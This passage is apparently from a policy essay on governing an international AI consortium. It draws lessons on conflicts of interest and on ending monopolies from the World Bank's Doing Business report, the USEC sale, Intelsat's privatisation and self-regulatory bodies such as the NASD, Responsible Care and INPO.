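Georgieva had earlier been at the centre of a dispute about altered data in *Doing Business*, an annual World Bank report that ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. The economist Simeon Djankov co-founded the report. Carpenter and Moss connect it with a 2002 article in which he and his colleagues concluded that strict rules on starting a business seemed mainly to benefit politicians and bureaucrats.

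In 2021 the law firm WilmerHale investigated irregularities in the report at the Bank's request, reviewing about 80,000 documents and interviewing more than three dozen current and former employees. In 2017, when Georgieva was the Bank's chief executive, its leaders were asking governments for more capital and needed China's support. Chinese officials had complained about their country's ranking, and a draft of the 2018 edition put China 85th, down from 78th the year before.

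WilmerHale found that senior staff in the office of the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, pressed the team to change its methods, and that Georgieva and Djankov pressed for changes to China's data. The team tried alternatives, such as including Hong Kong's figures, then altered the data on starting a business, obtaining credit and paying taxes. China again ranked 78th. The following April, governments agreed to a $13 billion capital increase. WilmerHale also found improper changes to the 2020 edition, including some that favoured Saudi Arabia, but did not find that the president's office or the Bank's board was involved.

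Georgieva said she fundamentally disagreed with the findings about her. Shanta Devarajan, an economist who had overseen the 2018 edition, said she had asked him to make sure the Chinese figures were right and had never pressed him to change them. The economist Joseph Stiglitz called the inquiry a hatchet job. In October 2021, after a review, the board of the IMF, which by then employed Georgieva, announced that the evidence did not conclusively demonstrate that she had played an improper role. The Bank had already discontinued the report.

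This case meets part of Carpenter and Moss's standard unusually well, because the published method provided a baseline and investigators could identify the altered figures. Intent remains in dispute. WilmerHale described the motive as the Bank's own need for money, so China would not have had to threaten anything. A consortium that depended on one government for its next data centre could likewise guess which conclusions that government wanted.

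The changes added less than one point to China's score out of 100, which moved it up seven places in the ranking. An equally small change in a model's score could decide whether it passed a safety test, and so whether the monopoly ended.

### The sale of the United States Enrichment Corporation

Managers may also profit from ending a public monopoly. In 1993 the US government moved its uranium enrichment business into a government-owned company, the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), which it planned to sell. USEC was the only company in the country that enriched natural uranium for reactor fuel. It also bought, on the government's behalf, fuel that Russia made by diluting 500 tonnes of weapons uranium under a disarmament programme planned to last twenty years.

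By 1998 private buyers had made offers for USEC, but its presidentially appointed board chose a public share sale instead, and the Treasury approved it. That July, investors bought 100 million shares at $14.25 each. The government received about $1.9 billion in all, including money that USEC borrowed.

The share sale suited William Timbers, the chief executive, and his colleagues because it left them in charge of a private company, with private-sector pay and the prospect of share awards. A new owner might have replaced them. The privatisation law of 1996 barred directors, officers and employees from acquiring shares on better terms than the public until the new company had elected its own directors. This prevented the crudest form of self-dealing, but they still benefited from keeping their jobs.

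Stiglitz had opposed the privatisation while chairing President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers. He argued in *Globalization and Its Discontents* (2002) that buying Russian fuel cost USEC more than making extra fuel itself, so a company seeking profit would want to import as little as possible. He also wrote that USEC had turned down a Russian offer of much larger deliveries and paid to keep the offer secret. This happened before the share sale, which suggests that the prospect of privatisation can change how a public body behaves while governments still own it.

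Defenders of the sale answered that a private company would be more efficient, that the share offering gave taxpayers good value and preserved an independent American supplier, and that the government could appoint another agent for the Russian fuel if USEC performed badly. They were partly right, since the programme finished in 2013 after Russia had diluted all 500 tonnes. But in 1999 USEC considered giving up its role because it was losing money on the imports. It stopped enriching uranium at its Ohio plant in 2001 and filed for bankruptcy in 2014. Old plants and low prices explain much of this decline, and the board might have chosen a share sale even if the managers had stood to gain nothing.

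The sale ended public ownership without creating competition, since USEC was still the only American enricher. A consortium could similarly hand its models to a private company and claim to have ended its monopoly. MacAskill's draft would require a two-thirds vote to transfer intellectual property to private companies. But the consortium's managers would still write most of the advice on that vote, and those who expected shares in the company would have a reason to report that the danger had passed.

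### When revenue favours delay and when it favours haste

Governments would have shares too. In the draft treaty, the founders' shares match their votes, with 52 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for the other eight together. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23 per cent would be for sale in stages to non-founding members, including companies. Investors would share the profits, but companies would have no votes.

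On money alone, a state with a share s gains from opening when

G > s(P − Q),

where P is the project's yearly profit under exclusivity, Q is its yearly profit after opening, and G is whatever else the state gains from opening, such as taxes on new AI companies. If s(P − Q) is larger than G, the difference is the state's private benefit from staying closed, b in the earlier model.

Suppose P is 400 billion dollars. If opening brings fierce competition, Q might fall to 100 billion. If the project owns patents and models that every newcomer has to license, Q might rise to 450 billion. The yearly gains and losses from opening, in billions of dollars and with invented values for G, are as follows:

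| Shareholder | Share of profits | Other gains from opening (G) | Net gain if competition cuts profits | Net gain if licences raise profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 120 | −36 | +146 |
| Average other founder | 1.9% | 15 | +9 | +16 |
| Excluded company that buys shares | 5% | 10 | −5 | +12.5 |

In this example, the United States opposes ending the monopoly if competitors would take the project's customers, but supports it if they would have to pay for licences. Its share and the evidence about safety are the same in both cases. The smaller founders want to end the monopoly either way, because they own too little of the project for its profits to matter much to them. Large shareholders sometimes want a monopoly to end, as the United States did when it pressed Intelsat to privatise.

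The excluded company would gain 10 billion dollars a year from entering the market, but it would lose more than that in dividends if competition cut the project's profits. Selling shares to such companies would therefore weaken the lobby for opening the market. It could also increase American voting power. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the countries' votes were scaled up to fill the gap, the American share of the votes would rise from 52 to 67.5 per cent, which is just over two-thirds and enough under the treaty text to make major decisions alone.

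A member's financial interest in ending the monopoly could also change as the project progressed. Founders would invest in proportion to their shares, and MacAskill expects that on current trends the largest training run will cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. The United States would pay 520 billion dollars of that, and an average smaller founder about 19 billion. A finance ministry that doubted it would recover this money might welcome an early end to the monopoly, or a quick sale to private investors. Once the profits arrived, the same ministry might conclude that the monopoly was still needed to protect the world.

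## Intelsat, a treaty monopoly that came to favour its own privatisation

Governments have already ended one technological monopoly they had created by treaty. The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, began in 1964 as a partnership between the United States and its allies to build a single satellite network for the world. In 1984 the American president decided to let private companies compete with it, over the opposition of every other member. By 1999 Intelsat's own managers and members wanted to privatise it. Intelsat is the closest precedent for an AI consortium and a model for MacAskill's draft treaty.

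### From interim to permanent treaty

American officials wanted a quick success in the space race and a way to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union did, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). They also expected the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private monopoly serving only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), whose shares went half to telecommunications carriers and half to the public, and told it to set up a network with foreign partners.

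The 1964 agreements were interim. The United States started with about 60 per cent of the votes and a guarantee that it would keep a majority, and COMSAT managed the system. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes on top of the American share, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. In exchange for these terms, the United States promised to negotiate a permanent treaty later.

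The promise came with a procedure that required Intelsat's governing committee to report on the options and the United States to call a conference. The committee reported in December 1968, and the conference opened in February 1969. Governments agreed the text of the treaty in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973. The treaty limited the American vote to 40 per cent, however much the United States used the satellites. COMSAT's role as manager ended in 1979.

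This is encouraging for interim treaties, since the United States, the founder that benefited most from the first arrangement, gave up much of its power. But the other members had every reason to hold it to its promise, because they gained that power. Most of them also owned a share of Intelsat through their state telephone offices, and the permanent treaty kept the aim of a "single global commercial telecommunications satellite system". An AI consortium's members might likewise renegotiate who controls the monopoly without seriously asking whether it should continue.

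### The test of "significant economic harm"

Under the interim agreements, nobody could set up a regional system. The permanent treaty loosened the monopoly by creating a procedure for approving regional systems, which Intelsat itself ran.

According to *Communication Breakdown?* (Katkin 2005), Intelsat's owners were "signatories", one named by each member government to invest in the system and use its satellites. In most countries the signatory was the state post and telephone office, and in the United States it was COMSAT. Signatories paid for the system in proportion to their use of it and held votes in roughly the same proportion on the Board of Governors, which ran the business.

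Article XIV(d), whose text appears in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981), required a member that wanted to set up or use a separate international system to send Intelsat the details first. The Board of Governors then advised the Assembly of Parties, in which each government had one vote. Within six months of the start of the procedure, the Assembly had to give its findings on whether the system was technically compatible with Intelsat's satellites and whether it would do Intelsat "significant economic harm", a phrase the treaty did not define.

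Intelsat's Assembly therefore had a stake in the decision it was making. The legal test required it to consider what Intelsat would lose, but did not require it to consider whether customers would gain more.

Defenders of the test usually argued that it prevented "cream-skimming". Suppose a circuit costs 10 dollars to provide on a busy route and 50 on a remote one, and Intelsat sells three busy circuits for every remote one. A uniform price of 20 dollars covers its costs. A competitor that serves only the busy route can charge 15 and take all of those customers, and Intelsat then has to charge 50 on the remote route or abandon it. Protecting Intelsat's income could therefore also protect poor countries, and a member that opposed a competitor might have had either aim.

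Under the treaty, the Assembly's findings were "recommendations", though Katkin calls its power a veto. A member that consulted Intelsat and then went ahead anyway would have faced political trouble but no obvious legal penalty, and Katkin doubts that Intelsat could have stopped it.

Intelsat approved several regional systems, starting with Western Europe's Eutelsat in 1979, then Palapa in South-East Asia and Arabsat in the Middle East. These systems were largely owned by Intelsat's own signatories or their governments, who recovered through them some of what they lost through Intelsat. Favouritism towards these insiders may explain the approvals, but so may the fact that a regional system took less valuable traffic than a private transatlantic competitor would have.

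### Competition across the Atlantic

On 28 November 1984, President Ronald Reagan determined that the national interest required separate international satellite systems. His administration at first limited them to private networks that did not connect to the public telephone system, which was Intelsat's main business. It still expected them to go through the Article XIV(d) consultation.

Two months later, Intelsat adopted a resolution urging its members not to take part in any separate system between the United States and Europe. Of the 109 members, only the United States did not support it. The other members did not then use the formal procedure to block these systems, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, authorised the first of them soon afterwards. In 1988 the company PanAmSat launched the first private American satellite for international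 service.

Both sides had something to gain. American businesses made more international calls than anyone else's, so they would benefit most from lower prices, and American companies wanted the licences. The United States had also lost much of its control over Intelsat in 1973. Most other members owned telephone monopolies that had invested in Intelsat, and many of the poorer ones had few other links to the world. Their near-unanimous opposition to competition is weak evidence that it would have done harm, because almost all of them had a share in Intelsat.

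The members' warning that American licences would endanger Intelsat's prosperity and political harmony was partly wrong. Intelsat had nearly 148 members by the late 1990s, and Katkin found in 2005 that its private successor still served every country. The warning about political harmony was closer to the truth, since rich countries lost interest in the shared system once they had alternatives.

In *Alpha Lyracom v. COMSAT*, PanAmSat's owners alleged that COMSAT and Intelsat had boycotted competing systems, delayed the compulsory consultations, set prices without regard to cost and bought more satellite capacity than they needed. A federal appeals court held in 1991 that both were immune, so it did not decide whether anyone had stalled on purpose.

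Stalling would have been useful to Intelsat. The six-month limit ran only from the start of the procedure, so time spent arguing over whether an application was complete might not have counted. Case-by-case approval of training runs would give an AI project the same opportunity to stall. The project would probably have legal immunity, so a company that suspected delay might be unable to challenge it in court.

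A competitor with a satellite in orbit still needed permission to sell its services in each country. Katkin quotes the FCC's observation that some signatories were both the licensing authority and the monopoly supplier in their home markets, which gave them a reason to license few competitors. In 2000, 80 of the 143 signatories were agencies of foreign governments. The United States could therefore license competitors only at its own end of a route. A national ministry that owned part of an AI consortium and also licensed data centres could keep competitors out in the same way, long after the consortium's exclusivity had formally ended.

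### Why the managers changed their minds

By 1999 Intelsat owned fewer than 20 of the more than 200 commercial satellites in geostationary orbit. Fibre-optic cables had taken even more of its business. AT&T completed the first one across an ocean in 1988, and by 1996 these cables carried three times as much of America's overseas telephone traffic as satellites did.

Treaty status had once protected Intelsat, but its managers came to describe it as a burden. Conny Kullman, the director general, told Congress in 1998 that Intelsat had to serve every point on the globe, charge everyone the same price and seek consensus among 143 members, none of which its competitors had to do. He called Intelsat "a somewhat handicapped player". The Board of Governors later added that the owners' unlimited liability made them too cautious, that competitors could watch Intelsat's slow decision-making, and that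 Intelsat could not easily raise money on the stock market.

Competitors described the same organisation as privileged because it paid no national income tax, courts could not hear lawsuits against it, and its owners controlled access to many national markets. Both descriptions were accurate but incomplete.

In 1997 the congressman Thomas Bliley introduced a bill to privatise Intelsat on terms that many of its competitors supported. The bill would have required foreign governments to give up their ownership and the successor companies to be independent of the signatories. The House of Representatives passed it in 1998 by 403 votes to 16, but the Senate did not take it up. Intelsat opposed the bill while its managers were asking for more commercial freedom. Both sides could want privatisation while disagreeing about who should keep Intelsat's advantages afterwards.

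Others had money at stake too. John Sponyoe, who ran a Lockheed Martin subsidiary, told senators in 1999 that Intelsat's structure might be a greater threat to Intelsat than to its competitors. Six months earlier, Lockheed Martin had agreed to buy COMSAT, which owned about a fifth of Intelsat.

| Party | What it wanted by 1999 | What it stood to gain or protect |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat's managers | Privatisation with few conditions | Freedom to set prices, raise money and enter new markets |
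| Signatories | Privatisation, with themselves as the first shareholders | Limited liability and shares they could sell |
| Private competitors | Privatisation that cut the signatories' ties | Easier access to national markets |
| Lockheed Martin | Fewer restrictions on Intelsat | A more valuable COMSAT |
| Poorer countries | Guarantees of service | Their connection to the rest of the world |

The United States had broken Intelsat's monopoly more than ten years before its managers came to favour privatisation, so they were not volunteering to give one up. Their private benefit from keeping treaty status (b in the earlier model) was positive in 1985 and negative by 1999. They could therefore have changed their position without becoming any more public-spirited.

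An AI consortium would not come to favour privatisation in this way while its ban held, because no competitors would make its treaty obligations expensive. Its managers might favour it if competitors began to evade the ban, or if they expected to stay in charge after privatisation, as USEC's managers did.

### The ORBIT Act and the sale

Intelsat's Assembly decided in 1999 to privatise the organisation, and in January 2000 a new company applied to the FCC for licences to run the satellites. That March, Congress passed the Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications (ORBIT) Act, although the State Department had said that no such law was necessary. The members had already decided to privatise, so the Act mainly affected how they did it.

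The Act set rules to limit conflicts of interest. The treaty organisation that remained could own no shares in the new company, and the two had to deal with each other at arm's length. No director, officer or manager of the company could hold such a post in the treaty organisation. Representatives of the signatories could not make up a majority of the company's board. The company's managers could not work for a signatory, or have a direct financial interest in one except through a blind trust or something similar. The signatories also had to reduce their ownership through a public share offering. Intelsat had to end the Article XIV(d) consultations, so it could no longer judge its competitors.

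Congress backed these rules with a reward and a threat. Once private, Intelsat could sell domestic services in the United States for the first time. Until it met the Act's criteria, it could not expand its American services, and if it missed the deadlines, it would lose much of its existing American business. About 22 per cent of its traffic went to or from the United States, so its members had to take these terms seriously.

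On 18 July 2001, Intelsat transferred its satellites and nearly all its other assets to Intelsat Ltd, a private company owned by the former signatories. Kullman became the company's chief executive. The Public Services Agreement obliged the company to keep serving the whole world, and Kullman had signed it for both the company and the remaining treaty organisation, known as ITSO. ITSO's *Chairman Document Combining All Terms of Reference* (2025) explains that he signed for ITSO as director general and gave up that post moments later.

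The bar on holding two posts therefore did not affect the signing of the contract that set out the company's duties. The harm was probably small, since governments had settled the terms. But a director of an AI consortium who expected to run its private successor might have years to shape both the contract and the evidence, so a similar rule would have to apply well before the handover.

The signatories took longer than planned to sell their shares. Congress moved the deadline from 2002 to 2004 and then to 2005, and finally allowed a private sale instead of a public one. There was a legitimate reason for delay, since investors had lost interest in telecommunications companies after 2000.

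The Act's penalties may have helped to complete Intelsat's privatisation. In 2004 Intelsat Ltd bought satellites that broadcast television directly to American homes, a service that it could not legally provide until its ownership changed. The FCC let it provide the service only until 14 March 2005. On 28 January 2005, private investors completed their purchase of the company, paying 3 billion dollars in cash and taking on 2 billion dollars of its debt. They had announced the deal in August 2004, so the March deadline may have made little difference.

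### The treaty organisation that stayed

Poorer countries worried that a private company would neglect them, so the members kept ITSO to supervise it. ITSO owns no satellites. Its job is to make sure the company covers the whole world, honours its contracts with "lifeline" countries that depend on it, and gives all customers fair access. It also looks after the members' shared interest in the orbital positions and radio frequencies whose use passed to the company in 2001.

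The amended treaty (*Amendments to the Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization*, Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, 2009) was to last at least twelve years from the transfer. Money set aside in 2001 would pay for ITSO during that time. The Assembly "may terminate" the treaty on the twelfth anniversary if two-thirds of the members present and voting agree. Katkin (2005) discussed ITSO's possible retirement in 2013.

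This is the reverse of a sunset clause, because ITSO would carry on if the members did nothing. If 86 members voted, the number that attended the Assembly in 2022, 29 of them could keep ITSO going against the wishes of the other 57.

In July 2012 the Assembly decided to continue the treaty until 18 July 2021, according to ITSO's list of its decisions. A later ITSO brochure says it did so because the company's public duties mattered as much as they had in 2001 and the members needed some way to protect them. In June 2022 the Assembly decided that the treaty "shall continue in effect", but the announcement, ITSO's *The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization Holds the 40th Meeting of the Assembly* (2022), gives no new end date.

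ITSO's 149 members pay nothing to belong. Once its original money ran out in 2013, the privatised company had to fund ITSO, its own supervisor, at a level that the two would negotiate "in good faith". The members therefore had no financial reason to ask whether they still needed ITSO. The company did have a financial reason to ask, but it had no vote.

Intelsat did have the power to withhold money. Advanced Television's *ITSO to bite the dust?* (2020) reported that when ITSO asked for almost 2 million dollars a year, Intelsat, by then in bankruptcy proceedings, alleged overspending and offered 50,000 dollars a month. ITSO's director general, Patrick Masambu, called for an assembly to discuss whether to disband the organisation or make it much smaller. This is weak evidence against the idea that officials always fight for their organisation's survival, although ITSO was running out of money.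 Some member governments supported ITSO through the bankruptcy, and ITSO still owed them money in 2025.

In July 2025 ITSO had to accept 356,000 dollars less than its approved budget and postpone staff salaries, according to its *AP-41 Working Group 5th Report* (2025). Two weeks later, the satellite company SES bought Intelsat and took over its obligations. ITSO's leaders had hoped to change their role even before the sale. ITSO's *DG Contribution to ToRs 1 3 and 5* (2025), from that May, describes moving away from a mainly supervisory relationship with the company as the organisation's "greatest opportunity". In October the chairman's paper proposed cooperation instead, a "broader vision statement" and funding agreements lasting several years.

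The October paper also acknowledges that the lifeline contract had ended at least three years earlier, and that ITSO had taken up training programmes that the treaty did not necessarily specify. This may suggest that ITSO was looking for new work after losing part of its old task. Capture theory would also predict that a supervisor would want a friendlier relationship with the company that pays its salaries.

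A more generous reading is that orbits and frequencies are scarce, and poorer countries may reasonably want someone to defend their claim to them. In a planning document, ITSO (2026) argues that growing competition for these resources makes treaty supervision more important. But in September 2025 the American delegate, Douglas May, questioned one of ITSO's plans, a proposal to preserve unused frequencies, which he thought had more to do with government control than with keeping people connected.

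ITSO's *News and Events* reports that its Assembly met again from 30 September to 2 October 2026, with 85 members present. The *Tentative Agenda* (2025) for the meeting included the funding agreement with SES and budgets for 2027 and 2028. ITSO costs about 2 million dollars a year and cannot keep anyone from launching a satellite, so it does little harm even if it has outlived its purpose. An AI body that outlived its purpose could do a great deal of harm if it still set the computing threshold.

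### Self-interest, cables and the Cold War

Self-interest is only one explanation for the end of Intelsat's monopoly and treaty status. Forethought attributes privatisation largely to a loss of support in rich countries. Competition there forced Intelsat to cut its prices, and the rule against price discrimination required it to cut them in poor countries too, where it could otherwise have charged much more. After the Cold War, the United States also had less reason to win goodwill through satellites. In its own account, ITSO emphasises competition, rapid innovation and the rising cost of capital.

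Reagan's decision came four years before the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable and five years before the fall of the Berlin Wall, so neither can have caused it, although telephone companies were already planning the cable. A better explanation is the American enthusiasm for deregulation that had already freed air fares, together with pressure from companies that wanted to launch satellites. Competition from cables and the end of the Cold War fit the 1999 decision to privatise much better, because by then cables carried most of the traffic and the Cold War had been over for years.

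Technology and self-interest both contributed to Intelsat's privatisation. Cables and competing satellites reduced the value of its treaty status, and self-interest helps to explain why its managers then wanted to give that status up. Technology alone does not explain why Intelsat opposed Bliley's bill. The guarantees for poorer countries are harder to explain by self-interest, because they limited what the new company could do, but those countries had votes in the Assembly, so the guarantees may have been partly a way to win their consent.

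Intelsat's internal forecasts from 1985 would be better evidence of its members' motives than any of this. If its analysts expected PanAmSat to do little damage while its delegates predicted ruin, the opposition was probably self-serving, but if the analysts also predicted ruin, the members may simply have been wrong.

### How far the satellite case applies to AI

The most important difference is that letting PanAmSat in too early could not have caused a catastrophe. At worst, Intelsat would have lost money, and remote countries would have paid more or waited longer for a connection. Governments could have repaired most of that with subsidies. H was therefore small, as it had been for air fares, so the United States could safely act on a guess.

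The same difference makes the end of Intelsat's monopoly a poor model for an AI consortium. Intelsat's largest member overrode everyone else, and customers benefited. If the most powerful member of an AI consortium did the same, it would be deciding alone that its companies no longer had to obey the ban. Other members might then start their own projects, leading to the race that the consortium was meant to prevent.

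Outsiders could also learn a lot without Intelsat's help. Private contractors built its satellites, the treaty exempted satellites used solely for national security, and anyone could compare its prices with cable prices. An AI treaty could hardly include a similar exemption, and the consortium's contractors could not legally build the same systems for anyone else.

Intelsat's members could openly say they were protecting its income, because the treaty required them to consider economic harm. An AI consortium would have to certify safety instead, so anyone who wanted to protect its income would have to present that aim as a safety warning. Outsiders would find such a warning much harder to check than a forecast of lost revenue.

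## What self-regulatory organisations have done with the same conflict

Intelsat judged applications from its own competitors, and many industries and professions have similar powers. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) makes and enforces rules for its members and is run or funded by their industry or profession. Governments accept this because the members know the trade best and usually pay for the supervision. A consortium that certified the end of its own monopoly would be given that task for the same reasons and would have the same conflict of interest.

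A self-regulatory organisation usually judges its members, however, while the consortium would judge itself. Honest stockbrokers lose customers when a dishonest one makes the news, so they have some reason to punish the offender. Nobody inside the consortium would have that reason to rule against it.

An SRO that protects its members tends to be too lenient with them, but many SROs also decide who may enter the trade, and there self-interest makes them strict. A consortium that protected its monopoly would similarly be too strict about opening. SROs' decisions on entry are therefore a better guide to how a consortium would treat outsiders than their leniency towards members is, though that leniency is the better guide to how it would judge its own systems.

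### Why an SRO investigates too little

The economists Peter DeMarzo, Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty modelled the problem in 2005. Van Koten and Ortmann assigned numerical values to the model and tested it in a laboratory in *Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (2014).

In the paper's main example, a client gives money to an agent, such as a broker, to invest. The investment returns 200 a quarter of the time and 20 otherwise, and only the agent sees which. An agent who receives 200 can report 20 and keep 180. The client can prevent this by paying a success fee whenever the agent reports 200, or can rely on the SRO to investigate reports of 20 and fine agents who lied. The more likely an investigation is, the smaller the fee has to be.

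Suppose the agent's satisfaction rises with the square root of money, and an agent caught lying loses everything. If the SRO investigates a share p of the low reports, the agent has no reason to lie as long as the fee is at least 180(1 − p)². The client has to offer the whole 180 if the SRO investigates none of the low reports, but only 45 if it investigates half of them.

Each investigation costs the SRO 10, which the clients pay. The clients have other uses for their money, worth between 5 and 105, and invest only if they expect to do better. The last two columns of the table are the payoffs from the experiment, and the others follow from its assumptions.

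| Low reports investigated | Success fee | Client's expected return | Clients who invest | Agents' payoff | Clients' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 180 | 20 | 15% | 10 | 1 |
| 32% | 83 | 42 | 37% | 17 | 7 |
| 67% | 20 | 55 | 50% | 11 | 13 |

The SRO acts in the agents' interest, so it investigates 32 per cent of the low reports. If it investigated none, the fees would be very high but few clients would invest. If it investigated 67 per cent, more clients would invest, but the agents would earn little from each. Although the agents compete for clients, weak enforcement gives them much of the power of a monopoly.

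Now suppose that a government that wants the best result for clients can also investigate, at a cost of 40 each time, after seeing what the SRO has done. If the SRO investigates 32 per cent, the government adds investigations, which raises the clients' payoff from 7 to 9 and cuts the agents' payoff from 17 to 10. If the SRO investigates 67 per cent, the government adds none and the agents get 11, so the SRO chooses 67 per cent.

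Van Koten and Ortmann had 168 people play this game and variants of it over ten rounds. By the last few rounds, 50 to 60 per cent of pairs made the choices the theory predicts. Random play in the simple version would produce those choices 11 per cent of the time. Participants in the government's role nearly always responded sensibly, but those in the SRO's role often failed to foresee the response. The results give the theory fair support, although the players could read every payoff from a table, which no real regulator can do.

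The threat works only if the government can see how strict the SRO is. *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation* (van Koten, 2018) examines what happens if the government finds out only afterwards. An SRO that has promised to investigate 67 per cent earns the agents a payoff of 11 if it keeps its word, but 17 if it quietly investigates 32 per cent while the government trusts it. A sensible government therefore ignores the promise and does all the investigating itself, so the SRO does none. The agents end up with 8 and the clients with 6, and both are worse off than if the promise had been believable. In a test with 216 participants, between 75 and 85 per cent of pairs reached this outcome.

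van Koten's remedy is for somebody to check that the SRO does what it announced, which can be a much lighter task than repeating its investigations. A consortium's member states could check in the same way whether it had run the tests it promised. They would find it harder to threaten to take over the testing, because the ban would leave few people outside the consortium who knew how to test such systems. In DeMarzo's model, the threat has force only if the government, acting alone, would investigate more than the SRO would.

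DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007), in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, add that an SRO's investigations can leave clients worse off by replacing the penalty of a bad reputation. Outsiders might similarly pay less attention to a consortium's past mistakes if it held a formal certificate.

### The missing eighths on Nasdaq

American share prices once moved in eighths of a dollar. Dealers on the Nasdaq stock market offered to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and kept the difference, called the spread. Many dealers competed to trade each share, which should have kept spreads narrow.

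In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), Christie and Schultz found that dealers almost never quoted prices ending in an odd eighth, such as 20⅛ or 20⅜, for 70 of 100 actively traded shares, including Apple. If all dealers avoid these prices, the narrowest possible spread between buying and selling prices is 25 cents instead of 12.5. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would then lose at least 250 dollars instead of 125. Trading activity and the other usual explanations for wide spreads did not explain the pattern, so Christie and Schultz asked whether the dealers were tacitly colluding.

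Newspapers reported the finding in May 1994. In a follow-up paper with Jeffrey Harris, Christie and Schultz found that dealers in Microsoft, Amgen and Cisco abruptly began to use odd eighths, and that spreads in those shares fell by nearly half. Some economists thought that ordinary features of the market, such as brokers' habit of sending orders to preferred dealers, could explain why dealers had rarely used odd eighths before. But those features don't easily explain such a sudden change.

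The dealers' SRO was the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which both owned Nasdaq and policed it. The SEC published its investigation of the NASD in 1996. At a meeting in June 1990, members of the NASD's trading committee had described the pricing convention as an "ethic" and said that dealers who narrowed a spread got calls asking why. The committee left the matter to a traders' association. In 1992 a senior executive wrote a memorandum about the missing prices and the pressure on dealers. It went to the NASD's top management, but the NASD still did not investigate.

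When Christie and Schultz's study appeared, the NASD denied the problem and paid for research to discredit the finding. One contract with an outside economist let the NASD suppress the results for $1,000. A consortium that commissioned outside safety research could put the same clause in its contracts.

The SEC's enforcement figures fit DeMarzo's model rather well. The NASD brought two formal cases against large firms for failing to honour their quoted prices in 1991, two in 1992, none in 1993 and two in 1994. In 1995, after it learned that the SEC was worried about the problem, it brought 13. Cases over late reporting of trades rose from 3 to 16 that year.

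The NASD was much tougher on firms that dealers disliked, which made heavy use of a system that automatically executed small orders at the dealers' quoted prices. It listed a special telephone number for complaints about abuse of the system and carried out "sweep" examinations of the firms. Committees composed largely of dealers' representatives also delayed membership applications from similar firms and imposed restrictions that the NASD's rules did not allow. The NASD said it believed the firms were causing serious problems, and the SEC accepted that some might have broken the rules but objected to the uneven treatment. A consortium that approved outsiders' training runs case by case could be just as selective while citing real dangers.

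The investigators did not find a secret agreement among all the dealers. The Justice Department, which ran its own inquiry, found no evidence of a deal in a "smoke-filled room". The NASD settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the findings. It gave people from outside the industry a majority on its board, put regulation in a separate subsidiary, and promised to spend an extra $100 million over five years, mainly on surveillance and enforcement.

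Separating the two functions created a new problem. Nine years later, Investment Executive reported, a second SEC report found that Nasdaq employees had noticed suspicious trading by a member firm and had not told the regulatory subsidiary. A consortium that put its safety assessors in a separate organisation would have to make sure its researchers still told the assessors what they saw.

Outsiders exposed the pricing convention because the prices were public and Nasdaq had a competitor. In 1989 the New York Stock Exchange told a Nasdaq-listed company in a letter that spreads were wider on Nasdaq, and the committee discussed that letter at its 1990 meeting. Outsiders would have neither source of information about a secretive consortium with no rivals.

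### Peer pressure in chemicals and nuclear power

After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Americans thought worse of every chemical company. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no targets for reducing pollution. Companies assessed their own progress, and nobody outside had to check it. When King and Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

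King and Lenox used government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from its size and branch of the industry. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to belong to the programme, and King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than other companies. An estimate for 1988 to 2001 that allows for the kinds of company that chose to join suggests that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent.

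From 2005, members had to be certified by a third party. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) made the same comparison for the likelihood and severity of accidents at 1,136 plants, and again found no significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, so this study could have missed a modest improvement. The results may have been disappointing because the certifiers checked how a company managed its safety and environmental work, not how much it polluted.

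The nuclear power industry has done better. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees described its methods in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). INPO sends teams of experienced engineers, many of them from other utilities, to inspect and rate each plant. It discusses the ratings at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, so the executive responsible for a badly run plant has to face colleagues whose businesses that plant endangers. Poor ratings can also raise a plant's insurance costs.

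Emergency reactor shutdowns in the United States fell from more than seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a decade later. INPO deserves only part of the credit, because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and utilities earn more from a reactor that stays on. INPO also failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the damage in years of inspections.

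Rees argues that INPO succeeded because another serious accident anywhere could have closed the whole industry, which gave each utility a strong interest in how the others ran their plants. Most utilities also sold electricity in separate territories, so they could share their methods without helping a competitor. INPO could also turn to the NRC, which had the power to shut plants down. King and Lenox report that INPO twice disclosed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

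King later said in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes draw on an outside threat, from government or campaigners, and evaluate compliance clearly and impartially. INPO had both, while Responsible Care had only weak versions of them in its early years.

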